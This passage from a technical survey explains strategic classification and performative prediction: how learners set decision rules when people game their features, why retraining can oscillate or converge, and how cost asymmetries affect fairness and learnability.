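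Commitment helps most near this case. As ρ approaches −1 and k falls towards 1/4 from above, the only remaining fixed point has a weight of about 4. Bad sellers then manipulate so much more than good ones that the two groups' ratings are almost the same, and the data are nearly useless. A learner who commits to a weight of 2 makes almost no error, because manipulation only halves the natural differences and the rule restores them by doubling.

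The learner's aims matter as well. Frankel and Kartik assume that it cares only about the natural action, but a college may value a student's ability to prepare for a test, because the same ability helps in later courses. Heavier use of the data makes them more informative about gaming ability, so a learner that values this trait enough should use them *more* than at the fixed point. If the learner wants to match a weighted average of the two traits and they are uncorrelated, the switch comes when gaming ability has a share above

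1 − (√(1 + 4m) − 1)/(2m).

This is 38% for m = 1 and 50% for m = 2. A firm that values high output on a trial project for its own sake may likewise want a steeper rule, to encourage effort. A government that cares about the time citizens waste on qualifying for a benefit has an added reason to choose a flatter one.

Evidence from Brazil suggests that the value of gaming ability matters in practice. *Stakes and Signals* uses a natural experiment in which similar students took the same standardized test, either as a low-stakes check on schools or as a high-stakes admission exam for the country's top universities. The gap between students from rich and poor families was wider on the high-stakes exam, which is consistent with wealthier students paying for preparation. Yet the higher stakes made scores more informative about how students later did at college. A model in which test preparation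 is pure noise would predict the opposite. The result fits the case where whatever helps students prepare also helps them at college, although a university that relied on the high-stakes scores for this reason would favour the rich.

Finally, the model compares only linear rules, and nonlinear ones can typically do better. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2024) gives an extreme example in which the learner accepts only two values of the data and responds to any other value with a very low decision. Both values may lie far from anything agents would naturally show. All agents have to distort their data to reach one of the two, and those with high natural actions tend to choose the upper value because it is nearer. If gaming ability varies enough, the learner learns more this way than from any linear rule. Ball considers the scheme unrealistic because it requires that agents can hit an exact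 value and cannot opt out. Linear rules are also simpler to announce and check, which matters for a learner whose promise has to be credible.

### Scores in place of raw data

Many learners cannot make such a promise, often because rivals would take advantage of it. Frankel and Kartik suggest that college admissions may therefore become less accurate as competition among colleges increases. But a learner that cannot commit in advance to how it will decide may still be able to limit the information it receives.

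Ball studies a learner, such as a bank, that sees a score instead of the underlying data. An intermediary observes several features of each agent, commits to a formula that combines them into the score, and wants the learner's decisions to be as accurate as possible. Ball's example is the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), whose credit score lenders must use for mortgages backed by the US agencies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. That score depends partly on the share of available credit a consumer uses, which people can reduce by spreading their spending over several cards without becoming any less likely to default.

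The intermediary cannot simply shrink all the weights, as a committed learner would, because the bank knows the formula and would scale the scores back up. Agents who foresaw this would manipulate as much as before. Each score therefore has to equal the average quality of the agents who receive it, so that the bank has no reason to adjust it.

Within this constraint, the intermediary can shift weight between features. It *underweights* some, giving each less weight than a regression on the resulting data would, and *overweights* others to keep the score correct on average. A bank that saw every feature would undo the shift, but one that sees only the score cannot tell which of many possible combinations of features produced it. If there is only one feature, a linear score reveals it completely, so the intermediary cannot help.

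Ball's running example has two features that are equally accurate without manipulation, but the standard deviation of gaming ability is twice as large for the second. Solving his equations with the variance of quality set to 1 gives the following weights.

| What the learner can do | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| See both features, with no manipulation | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
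| See both features, without commitment | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| See only the best score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| See both features and commit to a rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

A regression on the data that the best score generates would give weights of 0.335 and 0.289, so the score overweights the feature that agents manipulate more evenly and underweights the other. The gain in accuracy is very small here, and even full commitment recovers only about a twentieth of the accuracy lost to manipulation.

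When the natural errors in the features are uncorrelated, Ball finds that the intermediary overweights a feature more, or underweights it less, the larger the ratio σ_ε³/σ_δ. Here σ_ε is the standard deviation of the feature's natural error, and σ_δ is the standard deviation of agents' ability to game it. An accurate feature is therefore a candidate for underweighting, because its large weight attracts manipulation that a regression takes as given. It still gets more weight than a noisy feature that is equally open to gaming, but less than a regression would assign it.

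Adding random noise to the score does not help in this model either. Agents care about the average decision, so noise that leaves the average unchanged does not discourage manipulation and only makes the decisions less accurate. Ball leaves open whether competing scoring firms could preserve any of the gain. The effect of keeping the formula secret is also an open question. Secrecy might discourage all agents equally, but it might also lead them to guess differently about the formula and so manipulate less evenly.

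### When the learner gains by seeing less

Randomness can help when the learner has only a few possible decisions. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2024) illustrates this with a standard example from game theory. The learner is a bully who watches a stranger order breakfast and then decides whether to fight him. The bully wants to fight weak strangers and leave strong ones alone. Two-thirds of strangers are strong and prefer beer, while the rest are weak and prefer quiche. A stranger gains 1 from having the breakfast he prefers and 2 from avoiding a fight.

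If the bully sees the order, the order carries no useful information, because the weak would order beer if quiche led to a fight and beer did not. The bully therefore never fights, which is the right decision two-thirds of the time.

Now suppose the bully hears only from a waiter, who recommends a fight after half of the quiche orders and never after beer. A weak stranger who orders quiche gets his preferred meal, worth 1, and a half chance of avoiding a fight, also worth 1. Ordering beer would guarantee that he avoids a fight, which is worth 2, so he is willing to order quiche. Strong strangers order beer. A stranger is therefore certainly weak if the waiter recommends a fight, and strong with probability 4/5 if the waiter doesn't. The bully does best to follow the waiter's advice in both cases, and is now right five-sixths of the time.

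A bully who could commit to fighting half the people who order quiche would do equally well. But without the waiter, he would see the quiche, know that the stranger was weak, and fight every time.

Whitmeyer proves that hiding information in this way is as good as full commitment whenever the learner chooses between two actions, such as admitting or rejecting an applicant. Suppose an intermediary applies the best rule that a learner with commitment could use, and passes on only the recommended action. If the learner disobeyed one of the two recommendations, it would take the same action in every case. It could do that with no information, and the best committed rule is at least as good as acting without information, so the learner cannot gain by disobeying.

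With three or more actions, this argument fails because the learner can disobey in other ways. A committed learner might reward low types for their honesty with a middling decision. If only low types receive that decision, recommending it reveals that the agent is a low type, and a learner without commitment will choose the low decision instead.

Hiding data from a learner can also prevent extra initial information from hurting it. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, a slight change in the learner's initial beliefs eliminates an equilibrium in which the agent's message was partly informative, and the learner's expected payoff falls from 0.82 to 0.69. Public information about the agent can therefore leave the learner worse off. If the learner can choose in advance how much of the message it will see, its payoff stays at 0.82. Whitmeyer shows that, when there are two actions, this choice ensures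 that extra initial information never hurts the learner.

All these benefits depend on the learner being unable to commit to how it will use the data. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2023), in *Test-Optional Admissions*, study colleges that let applicants withhold their test scores. This policy is puzzling because a college that sees a score can still decide how much weight to give it. Dessein and colleagues show that under broad conditions, which allow for unequal costs of test preparation, a college that can commit to how it will use scores cannot gain by making them optional.

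## What happens when the learner keeps retraining

Learners usually respond to manipulation by *retraining*. The learner collects data from agents who have adapted to the current rule, fits a new rule to those data, deploys it, and repeats this once agents have adapted again. If this process settles, it does so at a fixed point, but it can also cycle between rules.

### Retraining in the linear model

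In the linear model of Frankel and Kartik, with natural action and gaming ability uncorrelated and both means zero, a regression on data produced under a weight β has slope 1/(1 + k²β²), where k = mσ_γ/σ_η. A learner that retrains therefore replaces its weight each time as follows:

β → 1/(1 + k²β²).

When this formula is applied repeatedly with k = 1, a learner that starts with the naive weight of 1 moves to 0.50, 0.80, 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and eventually settles at the fixed point of 0.68. With k = 3, the weight never stops oscillating. Losses in the table are scaled so that ignoring the data would give a loss of 1.

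| Refit | Weight β | Error on the data used for the fit | Error once agents respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| 2nd | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3rd | 0.92 | 0.08 | 6.38 |
| 4th | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Long run, high | 0.87 | 0.13 | 5.24 |
| Long run, low | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Each refit is correct for the data it was fitted to. When the weight is 0.13, agents hardly manipulate their data, so the data look reliable and the regression gives a weight of 0.87. Agents then manipulate heavily, and the next regression gives 0.13 again.

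To find the two long-run weights, call them a and b. Each must be the refit of the other:

a(1 + k²b²) = 1 and b(1 + k²a²) = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (a − b)(1 − k²ab) = 0. The weights differ, so ab = 1/k², and putting this back into either equation gives a + b = 1. Two numbers with this sum and product are

½(1 ± √(1 − 4/k²)).

The two weights that retraining could alternate between are real and distinct only if k is above 2. Below 2, no such pair exists, and retraining settles at the fixed point from any start. This is because a higher weight always leads to a lower refitted weight, so the weights in every second round move steadily in one direction and must approach either the fixed point or one member of such a pair.

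The loss at any weight β is (1 − β)² + k²β⁴. For k = 3, this is about 5.2 at the high weight and 0.76 at the low one. The average is about 3, so the learner would do better to ignore the data (β = 0), which gives a loss of 1. The fixed point, at a weight of 0.40, has a loss of 0.60, and the best committed weight, 1/3, has a loss of 0.56. Most of the harm therefore comes from failing to settle, since settling at the fixed point instead of the best committed weight adds only about 0.04 to the loss.

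A second learner using the same data effectively doubles k, which can start the swings. With k = 1.5, either learner would settle on its own, but if the two retrain at the same time, they alternate between 0.87 and 0.13.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the paper that introduced performative prediction, gave a general condition for retraining to settle. It depends on three quantities:

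- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move when the rule changes by one unit. The distance between two datasets is the average distance by which one would have to move the points of the first to turn it into the second.
- The *smoothness* L limits how much the slope of the learner's loss changes when a data point moves by one unit.
- The *curvature* c is the least rate at which that slope steepens as the rule moves away from its best value.

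Take two rules a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most Lεd. With curvature c, a change of that size moves the best-fitting rule by at most Lεd/c. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two rules by at most

r = εL/c.

If r is below 1, there is exactly one stable rule, and retraining approaches it from any starting rule. With r = 1/2, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable rule by a factor of about a thousand.

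Perdomo and colleagues show by counterexample that none of the three requirements can simply be dropped. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, much as drivers might jam a road that a forecast describes as clear. A tiny change in the rule can reverse the outcome, so no ε is large enough. Retraining alternates between forecasting 0 and 1, and no stable forecast exists. In another example, the loss has no curvature, so a tiny change in the data can move the best-fitting rule from one end of its range to the other. Retraining can then alternate for ever, even if people barely react.

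The condition guarantees that retraining will converge even in the worst case, but retraining often converges when the condition isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that scored 18,357 people from a real credit dataset, assuming that applicants could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Full retraining met the condition only at the lowest sensitivity they tried. They also tested a gradual version, which takes one small step towards a better fit in each round. It converged at low sensitivities, although none of them met its own condition. At high sensitivities, neither method converged. The simulation used a formula to generate applicants' responses, so it tests the mathematics but provides little evidence about how real borrowers behave.

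With several learners, convergence depends on who influences whom as well as how strongly. Suppose there are two learners, and moving either one's rule by one unit can move each learner's next fit by 0.6. Either would converge alone, but if both rules move by one unit, each fit can move by 1.2. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, put all such influences into a matrix and prove that joint retraining converges if the matrix's *spectral radius*, the long-run factor by which the network multiplies a disturbance, is below 1. Ten learners in a ring, each affecting only the next by 0.5, pass this test, although an earlier test that lumps all the influences together would not certify them. Mahrous and Di Pietro also construct cases with a spectral radius above 1 in which any learner limited to local information keeps accumulating losses over a long period.

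### Stable rules and best rules

A stable rule may still perform worse than the best rule, which is called performatively optimal. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a forecast that influences the event it predicts. Each case has a feature X, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The learner chooses a number θ and forecasts that the event has probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so a forecast further from ½ makes the likelier outcome even more likely. Retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ and settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), whereas the best choice is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

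With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the stable value is about 0.13. When X = 1, the forecast is then 63%, which is exactly how often the event happens. The best value is 0.2, which gives a forecast of 70% for an event that happens 65% of the time. This forecast is wrong on average, but its squared error is slightly lower (0.230 against 0.232) because it makes the event more predictable. Here the best rule reacts more strongly than the stable one, whereas in the linear model of gaming it reacts less strongly. A learner therefore can't tell which way to adjust just from knowing that the stable and best rules differ.

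Perdomo and colleagues also show that if moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most M, every stable rule lies within 2Mε/c of every best rule. A learner that retrains until it settles will therefore end up close to the best rule when people react only a little and the loss is sharply curved. This bound is of little use when people react strongly, which is also when retraining is most likely to fail.

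### Helping retraining to settle

One remedy is to change the rule more slowly. In the linear model with k = 3, if the learner moves only halfway to each new regression slope, the weight goes from 1 to 0.55, 0.41 and then 0.40, where it stays. The same thing happens if the learner adopts each new slope in full but agents move only halfway towards their new response before the next refit.

Keeping old data has a similar effect. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that refitting on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than ordinary retraining. In the linear model, pooling the last two rounds equally makes the fixed point stable for any k, at least for weights that start close to it.

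A third remedy is *regularization*, which adds a penalty for large weights to the learner's loss. Statisticians normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it increases the curvature c and so reduces r. If the penalty in the linear model is δβ², each retraining replaces β with 1/(1 + δ + k²β²). With k = 3 and δ = 1, the weight settles at 1/3, the best committed weight. The penalty works as a commitment because the learner keeps using 1/3 even though an ordinary regression on the resulting data would give 0.5. Choosing the right penalty also requires knowing k.

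*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows what regularization can achieve when predictions influence outcomes. Suppose a video's own appeal accounts for 2 minutes of watch time, and each minute the platform predicts adds 3 more because the platform promotes the video. If the platform first predicts 0 and retrains without a penalty, its predictions go to 2, 8 and 26 and keep growing. With a penalty of δ = 5, each new prediction is (2 + 3f)/6, where f is the old one, and the predictions settle at 2/3 of a minute. The prediction for a video with twice the appeal settles at twice that. The platform therefore ranks the videos correctly but predicts the wrong watch times.

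Hardt also finds a shortcut to the stable prediction. If each predicted minute added only 0.9, unpenalized predictions would go from 0 to 2, then to 3.8, and slowly approach 20. The first two changes are 2 and 1.8, so the learner can divide the second by the first to get the feedback of 0.9. It can then calculate the stable prediction, 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and adopt it at once.

This formula does not apply to agents who game their features, because the refit no longer changes in proportion to the current rule. In the linear model, though, the learner can calculate k and go directly to the fixed point or to the committed weight. For example, if a weight of 1 produces data with a regression slope of 0.1, then 1 + k² = 10 and k = 3. This calculation assumes that the two traits are uncorrelated and that the learner eventually sees agents' true natural actions.

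As far as anyone knows, no method can find a stable rule quickly on every problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once r is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable rule can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which computer scientists believe has no efficient algorithm. This holds even for a squared loss and data that respond linearly to the rule. The result concerns the hardest cases with many parameters, so it does not rule out easy ones such as the linear model, where solving a single equation gives the fixed point.

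### How speed decides who leads

So far, agents have had time to respond to each rule before the learner changes it. Zrnic and colleagues argue that a learner that updates faster than agents adapt ends up following them. They call this learner *reactive*, and they call a learner *proactive* if it updates more slowly than agents adapt.

If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past the current version. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, they do better to write emails that will still get through after the filter has reacted. In effect, the spammers move first and the filter follows. Zrnic and colleagues also cite a study of ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to create a shortage, waited for the platform's algorithm to raise fares, and then logged back on.

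It can be proved that, under suitable conditions, a proactive learner can reach its best outcome as leader, while a reactive learner lets agents reach their best outcome as leaders.

A regression with one feature shows why both sides may prefer that agents lead. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the true coefficient is 1, and agents can raise the feature by up to 3 at no cost. The learner predicts θx, and agents want high predictions. If all agents shift by μ, the learner's best coefficient is 1/(1 + μ²), and the average prediction rises from 0 to μ/(1 + μ²).

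| Who leads | Agents' shift | Learner's coefficient | Learner's loss, apart from noise | Rise in the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Agents | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the learner leads, agents shift as far as they can under any positive coefficient on the feature, so the learner chooses a very low one. When agents lead, they know that a larger shift will make the learner choose a lower coefficient, so they shift by only 1, and both sides gain. If agents could shift by at most 1, the order of play would make no difference.

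This example requires that the learner's formula have no constant, a restriction few real learners face. Everyone shifts by the same amount, so a learner with a constant could subtract the shift and recover the original data. Zrnic and colleagues also prove that both sides do at least as well when agents lead in a form of logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. There, only agents with negative labels alter their data, so subtracting the same amount from everyone would not undo the manipulation. In their simulations of this case, the advantage disappeared when 90% of agents had positive labels or when agents could make only small changes.

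The analysis also takes the agents' pace as given. If agents could choose their pace too, and both sides wanted to lead, each would try to update more slowly than the other. Zrnic and colleagues note that this could prevent any interaction at all.

### Agents who foresee retraining

In the regression example, agents can lead only if they hold back together. A single agent among thousands has no effect on the coefficient, so each would do better to shift by 3 whatever the others did. *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) therefore distinguishes agents who foresee retraining individually from agents who coordinate.

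They model individual foresight with *level-k thinking*, an idea from behavioural economics (k here counts steps of reasoning and is unrelated to the k in the linear model). A level-1 agent responds to the current rule. A level-2 agent assumes that everyone else is at level 1, predicts the rule the learner will fit to their data, and responds to that rule. Higher levels continue in the same way. For example, a level-2 job applicant might leave popular buzzwords out of a résumé, expecting them to lose their value once everyone uses them.

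This foresight speeds up convergence. Zhu and colleagues prove that if r is below 1 and every agent is at level 2, each round multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most r² instead of r. With r = 1/2, the factor falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and with an even mix of level-1 and level-2 agents it is 3/8. In the linear model with k = 1, level-2 agents move the learner's weight from 1 to 0.80, 0.73 and then 0.70, which is every second weight on the path that level-1 agents produce.

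Retraining leads to the same stable rule whether or not agents look ahead. Once the rule is stable, the next rule is identical to the current one, so foresight doesn't change how agents respond. Agents can gain from outwitting others only while the rule is still changing.

Agents who coordinate can change where retraining settles. Suppose a learner places a depot at the average of the locations that users report. Users can report any of three sites, A, B and C, which are the corners of an equilateral triangle and each one kilometre from its centre. Every user's loss is the sum of the squared distances from the depot to A, to B and to the site they reported. If users spread their reports evenly across the sites, the depot is at the centre and everyone's loss is 3. All three sites are then equally far from the depot, so no user gains by changing only their own report. If all users agree to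 report only A or B, in equal numbers, the depot moves to the midpoint between those sites and everyone's loss falls to 2.25.

How much a group can gain from coordination depends on how its interests relate to the learner's. Zhu and colleagues start from the stable rule that selfish agents would reach and ask two questions about it. How much would agents gain if the rule moved, and how strongly would the coordinated data push the learner to move it? They combine the answers in an *alignment term* Φ, which is large when the learner's push is along the directions that matter to agents. Directions in which the learner's loss is nearly flat count for more, because small changes in the data move the rule further there. When the data respond linearly to the group's strategy, the gain from coordination is at most

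Φ²/(2g),

where g measures how sharply the group's utility curves around its best strategy. In the depot example the limit is 1 and the actual gain is 0.75.

The gain is zero if agents' utility is a multiple of the learner's loss. If their interests align, selfish behaviour is already best for the group. If their interests are directly opposed, the group loses as much by distorting its data as it gains from moving the rule. The scope for steering is greatest between these extremes. If the learner is optimised for accuracy and agents want its predictions to follow some pattern of their own, they can all relabel their data to fit that pattern. The learner will then reproduce it, whereas one person's false label would have made no difference.

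A larger group does not always do better for its members. Zhu and colleagues simulated groups of borrowers who misreported their age or number of dependants to a lender whose interests directly opposed theirs. Members gained most when the group was tiny, because the lender's model hardly reacted to them, and gained less as the group grew. In another simulation, where the group wanted to move the model to a particular target, a strategy designed for 30% of the population overshot the target when more people joined.

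Coordination can also make retraining steadier. If a fraction α of agents follow a fixed plan regardless of the current rule, only the rest respond to each update, and the factor r falls to (1 − α)r. The learner then settles faster, on a rule that depends on the group's plan.

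## Learning a yes-or-no decision rule from altered features

*Strategic classification* is the study of how to learn yes-or-no decision rules, such as those used by lenders, colleges and spam filters, when agents alter their data. Agents spend money or effort to change their *features*, the recorded facts that the rule uses, while their true label, such as whether they would repay a loan, stays the same. When a learner grades agents on a sliding scale, every small change to the features may bring a small reward. Under a yes-or-no rule, an agent gains only if the change turns a no into a yes, so it changes its features just enough to be accepted or not at all.

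Brückner and Scheffer studied an early version of this problem in 2011, in which a single opponent, such as a spammer, alters a whole sample of data and incurs a penalty equal to the squared distance moved. Hardt and colleagues instead let every agent alter its own features. They also evaluate a rule on the whole population, not just the sample, so their guarantees cover people who are not in the learner's data.

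### A cut-off that allows for gaming

Suppose applicants' test scores would be spread evenly from 0 to 100 without gaming, and everyone who would score 60 or more is qualified. Each point added by gaming uses up a tenth of the benefit of acceptance, so nobody will add more than 10 points. If the cut-off is 60, everyone with an ungamed score of at least 50 gets in, and a fifth of those accepted are unqualified.

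The learner can correct this by raising its cut-off by the same 10 points. An applicant with a true score of 60 would break even by inflating it to 70, while one with 59 would lose by doing so. Assume that applicants who break even go ahead. A cut-off of 70 then accepts all the qualified applicants and no others, even though the learner cannot tell a genuine 70 from an inflated one.

This accuracy places a burden on qualified applicants with true scores between 60 and 70. Someone with a true score of 65 has to give up half the value of acceptance to gain five points that have nothing to do with their ability.

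| Cut-off | Unqualified people accepted, per 100 applicants | Average cost to qualified people, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0% |
| 65 | 5 | 3% |
| 70 | 0 | 12.5% |

A cut-off of 65 removes half the errors and imposes a quarter of the burden that 70 does. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, accuracy rises to a single peak as the threshold goes up, while the burden on qualified people never falls. A learner that commits to the most accurate rule therefore imposes the heaviest burden of any threshold worth considering. The paper argues that most institutions should choose a threshold between the naive one and the peak.

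### When one group can game more cheaply

A second group of the same size pays half as much for each added point, perhaps because its members already have tutors. They can add up to 20 points, so the cut-off that sorts them perfectly is 80. No single cut-off sorts both groups perfectly. A cut-off of 70 admits members of the second group with true scores as low as 50, while a cut-off of 80 requires a true score of 70 from the first group and shuts out its qualified members with scores in the 60s.

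Every cut-off from 70 to 80 misclassifies 5% of all applicants, but the errors affect different people. At 70 the learner wrongly accepts a tenth of the low-cost group, and at 80 it wrongly rejects a tenth of the high-cost group. If the low-cost group is even slightly larger, 80 becomes the most accurate choice. A learner might instead minimize the higher of the two groups' error rates, which is the aim in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024). It would then choose 75 and misclassify 5% of each group. Using a cut-off of 70 for the high-cost group and 80 for the low-cost group would remove the errors, but the learner would have to know each applicant's group and have permission to use it.

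*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* finds that a higher cut-off also widens the gap in burden between the two groups. At a cut-off of 70, the burden averages 12.5% of the prize in the high-cost group and about 6% in the other. At 80, the averages are 50% and 25%, including qualified people who would find the burden too high.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019) studied groups with unequal costs and found that subsidizing the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off. In the cut-off example, suppose that most applicants belong to the high-cost group, so the learner sets the cut-off at 70. A subsidy then halves that group's cost per point. Everyone can now add 20 points, so the learner raises the cut-off to 80 and makes no mistakes, but no applicant gains. For a member of the subsidized group with a true score of 65, the cost of getting in rises from half the prize for 5 points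 to three-quarters of it for 15. In the other group, applicants with true scores in the sixties also face higher costs, and those with true scores in the fifties no longer get in.

### Learning the rule from a sample

So far the learner has known which scores count as qualified. Hardt and colleagues ask what it can do with only a sample of labelled people who have not yet gamed. Their main result covers *separable* costs, where moving from features x to features z costs

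max(0, c₂(z) − c₁(x)).

The cost of changing features from x to z is c₂(z), which depends on the new features, minus c₁(x), which depends on the features the agent already has. For a family that buys books to impress a school, the cost is the price of the additional books.

With such costs, every rule acts as a cut-off on c₁(x), because all agents who need to move can go to z*, the accepted position that costs least to reach. Hardt and colleagues value acceptance over rejection at 2, so an agent is accepted exactly when c₁(x) is above c₂(z*) − 2. The learner therefore has to estimate only the cut-off, even if the true pattern of who is qualified is too complicated to learn by ordinary methods. Its accuracy then comes close to the best that any rule could achieve against these agents, although even that may be poor.

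Other costs can make the problem much harder. If agents have k ways to game, each with its own separable cost, and use the cheapest, the computing time grows exponentially with k. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists. They also tested their approach on spam review data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of what each change would cost a spammer. It beat a standard classifier even when the estimate was quite inaccurate and spammers gamed only a little.

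Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, study how many examples a learner needs. The usual measure is the *VC dimension* of a set of rules, the largest number of cases that the rules can sort in every possible way. Cut-offs on one score have VC dimension 1, because no cut-off can accept the lower of two people and reject the higher. Sundaram and colleagues count the ways of sorting people after they have responded to each rule. The resulting dimension is at most 2 when costs are separable. For rules that add up d weighted features, it is at most d + 1, the same limit as without gaming, provided that the same change costs everyone the same. If the cost of a change can depend on where a person starts, the dimension is infinite even with two features, and no amount of data guarantees a good rule. These results assume that the learner trains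 on unaltered features.

### Manipulation graphs

Many ways of gaming are separate actions, such as opening a credit card or retaking a test. A *manipulation graph* has a point for every possible set of features and an arrow from x to z if someone with features x can change them to z. In the cut-off example with whole-number scores, each score has arrows to the ten scores above it. An agent follows an arrow only if it leads from rejection to acceptance.

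The learner sees only the features that agents present in response to the current rule. Under a cut-off of 70, an applicant who presents a score of 70 might have any true score from 60 to 70, and the learner can't tell from the data what score the same applicant would have presented under a cut-off of 65.

Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, find that a learnable set of rules remains learnable under gaming if no agent has more than some fixed number k of possible moves. When agents come at random from a fixed population and the learner knows the graph of possible moves, gaming multiplies the number of examples needed by roughly log k. Going from ten possible moves to a thousand therefore only triples this factor. The result holds even if the learner sees only altered features, because it can accept everyone during training, so that nobody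 has a reason to move and all features are genuine. Without a limit on k, even very simple sets of rules can become unlearnable.

Cohen and colleagues show that learning is still possible when the learner does not know the graph but has a finite list of candidates. The learner sees where an agent moved but not where else it could have moved, so a graph that allows every move would fit any data. Their method therefore chooses the graph that allows the fewest moves while still explaining the data.

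### Learning while making real decisions

A lender that accepts everyone in order to learn bears the losses. When mistakes made during learning count, theorists measure a learner by its *mistake bound*, the largest number of mistakes it can make on any sequence of agents. They usually start with the *realizable* case, in which some rule on the learner's list would make no mistakes once agents had responded to it.

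Without gaming, the learner can take a majority vote of the rules that have been right so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so a list of 1,000 rules leads to at most ten mistakes. With gaming, this method can keep making mistakes forever. Suppose there are 1,000 certificates, and each rule accepts the holders of a different one. A capable applicant has no certificates but could obtain any one of them. Under any single rule, this applicant would get the required certificate and be accepted. But the majority vote accepts nobody, because 999 of the rules vote against the holder of any one certificate. The learner wrongly rejects the applicant, and since every rule would have led to the applicant being accepted, it eliminates none and repeats the mistake with the next such applicant.

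*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) replaces the majority vote with a method that makes at most about k log N mistakes, where N is the number of rules and k is the number of possible moves. Cohen and colleagues extend this to infinite lists of rules using the *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes even the best learner can be forced to make when nobody games. Gaming multiplies this number by about log k if the learner sees each agent's original features before choosing a rule. If the learner sees them only afterwards, the factor is about k for learners that do not randomise.

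Timing matters even more when agents differ in how far they can move and the learner does not know their limits. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) compares four settings, and the learner finds out the true label in all of them. In the first, the learner sees the original features before choosing its rule and the altered features afterwards, like a teacher who knows students' abilities before setting a take-home exam and later sees their possibly assisted work. In the second, the learner sees both the original and the altered features, but only after choosing its rule, like a college that requires all of an applicant's test results and counts only the best. The last two settings are harder, because the learner sees only the altered features in one and neither set of features in the other. The table leaves out constants and minor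 factors, and it covers the case where each agent can move up to some personal distance in any direction.

| What the learner sees | Mistakes in the worst case | Agents needed for an error rate of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Original features before choosing a rule, altered features after | log N | (log N)/ε |
| Both, after choosing | N | (log N)²/ε |
| Altered features only | N | unknown |
| Neither | N | N/ε |

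The log N in the top row comes from Strategic Halving. For example, a learner with a list of possible cut-offs might see an applicant with a true score of 62 and pick the median cut-off, say 75. If the applicant fails to reach 75 but turns out to be qualified, the right cut-off must be within the applicant's reach and therefore below 75. If the applicant reaches 75 but turns out to be unqualified, the right cut-off must be out of reach and therefore above 75. Either mistake eliminates half the list. When the rules are more complicated, the learner ranks them by how far the applicant would have to move to satisfy each one, so it must see the applicant before choosing a rule.

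The certificate example shows why the other rows are so much worse. If the learner accepts nobody, a capable applicant without a certificate reveals the mistake but doesn't rule out any rule. If it accepts people without certificates, an applicant who has none and could never get one also reveals the mistake without ruling anything out. If it accepts one certificate, an unqualified holder of that certificate rules out only that rule. A learner that does not randomise can therefore make 999 mistakes before it finds the right rule.

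When the learner sees both the original and altered features after choosing a rule, learning is much easier if agents are drawn at random than if an adversary picks the sequence. But the efficient method produces a rule that was not on the original list: it accepts anyone whom either of two listed rules would accept. Shao and colleagues show that if the changes agents can make don't depend on distance, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to N, even in the easiest setting.

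### Stackelberg regret

Often no rule is perfect, so a natural standard for the learner is *regret*, its total loss minus that of the best single rule in hindsight. Calculating regret on the recorded data would be misleading, because people would have altered their features differently under another rule. Suppose the learner in the cut-off example used a cut-off of 60. The unqualified people who got in all show exactly 60, so a cut-off of 61 looks almost perfect in the recorded data. But if the learner had announced 61, everyone with a true score of 51 or more would have reached it.

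*Stackelberg regret* compares the learner with the best fixed rule on the data that this rule would itself have produced. Write β for a rule and x̂ₜ(β) for the features that agent t would show in response to it. If the learner used the rules β₁, …, βₙ, its Stackelberg regret is

Σ loss(βₜ, x̂ₜ(βₜ)) − min over β of Σ loss(β, x̂ₜ(β)).

In the example, this standard compares the learner with a cut-off of 70. The two kinds of regret can conflict. Podimata cites a 2020 result that, in some problems, every method with low ordinary regret has Stackelberg regret that grows in proportion to the number of agents, and vice versa.

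*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) shows how to keep this regret low using only altered features. The learner never sees agents' original features or costs, which can differ between agents. It makes small random changes to the weights in its rule and uses the resulting loss to estimate which direction would reduce the loss. This works because, under the paper's conditions, the learner's loss is bowl-shaped, so steps that reduce the loss lead towards the best rule. The conditions require that the cost of a change rise faster than its size, as the squared distance does. If the cost were only proportional to the size, an agent who wanted the highest possible score would either leave its features unchanged or change them without limit.

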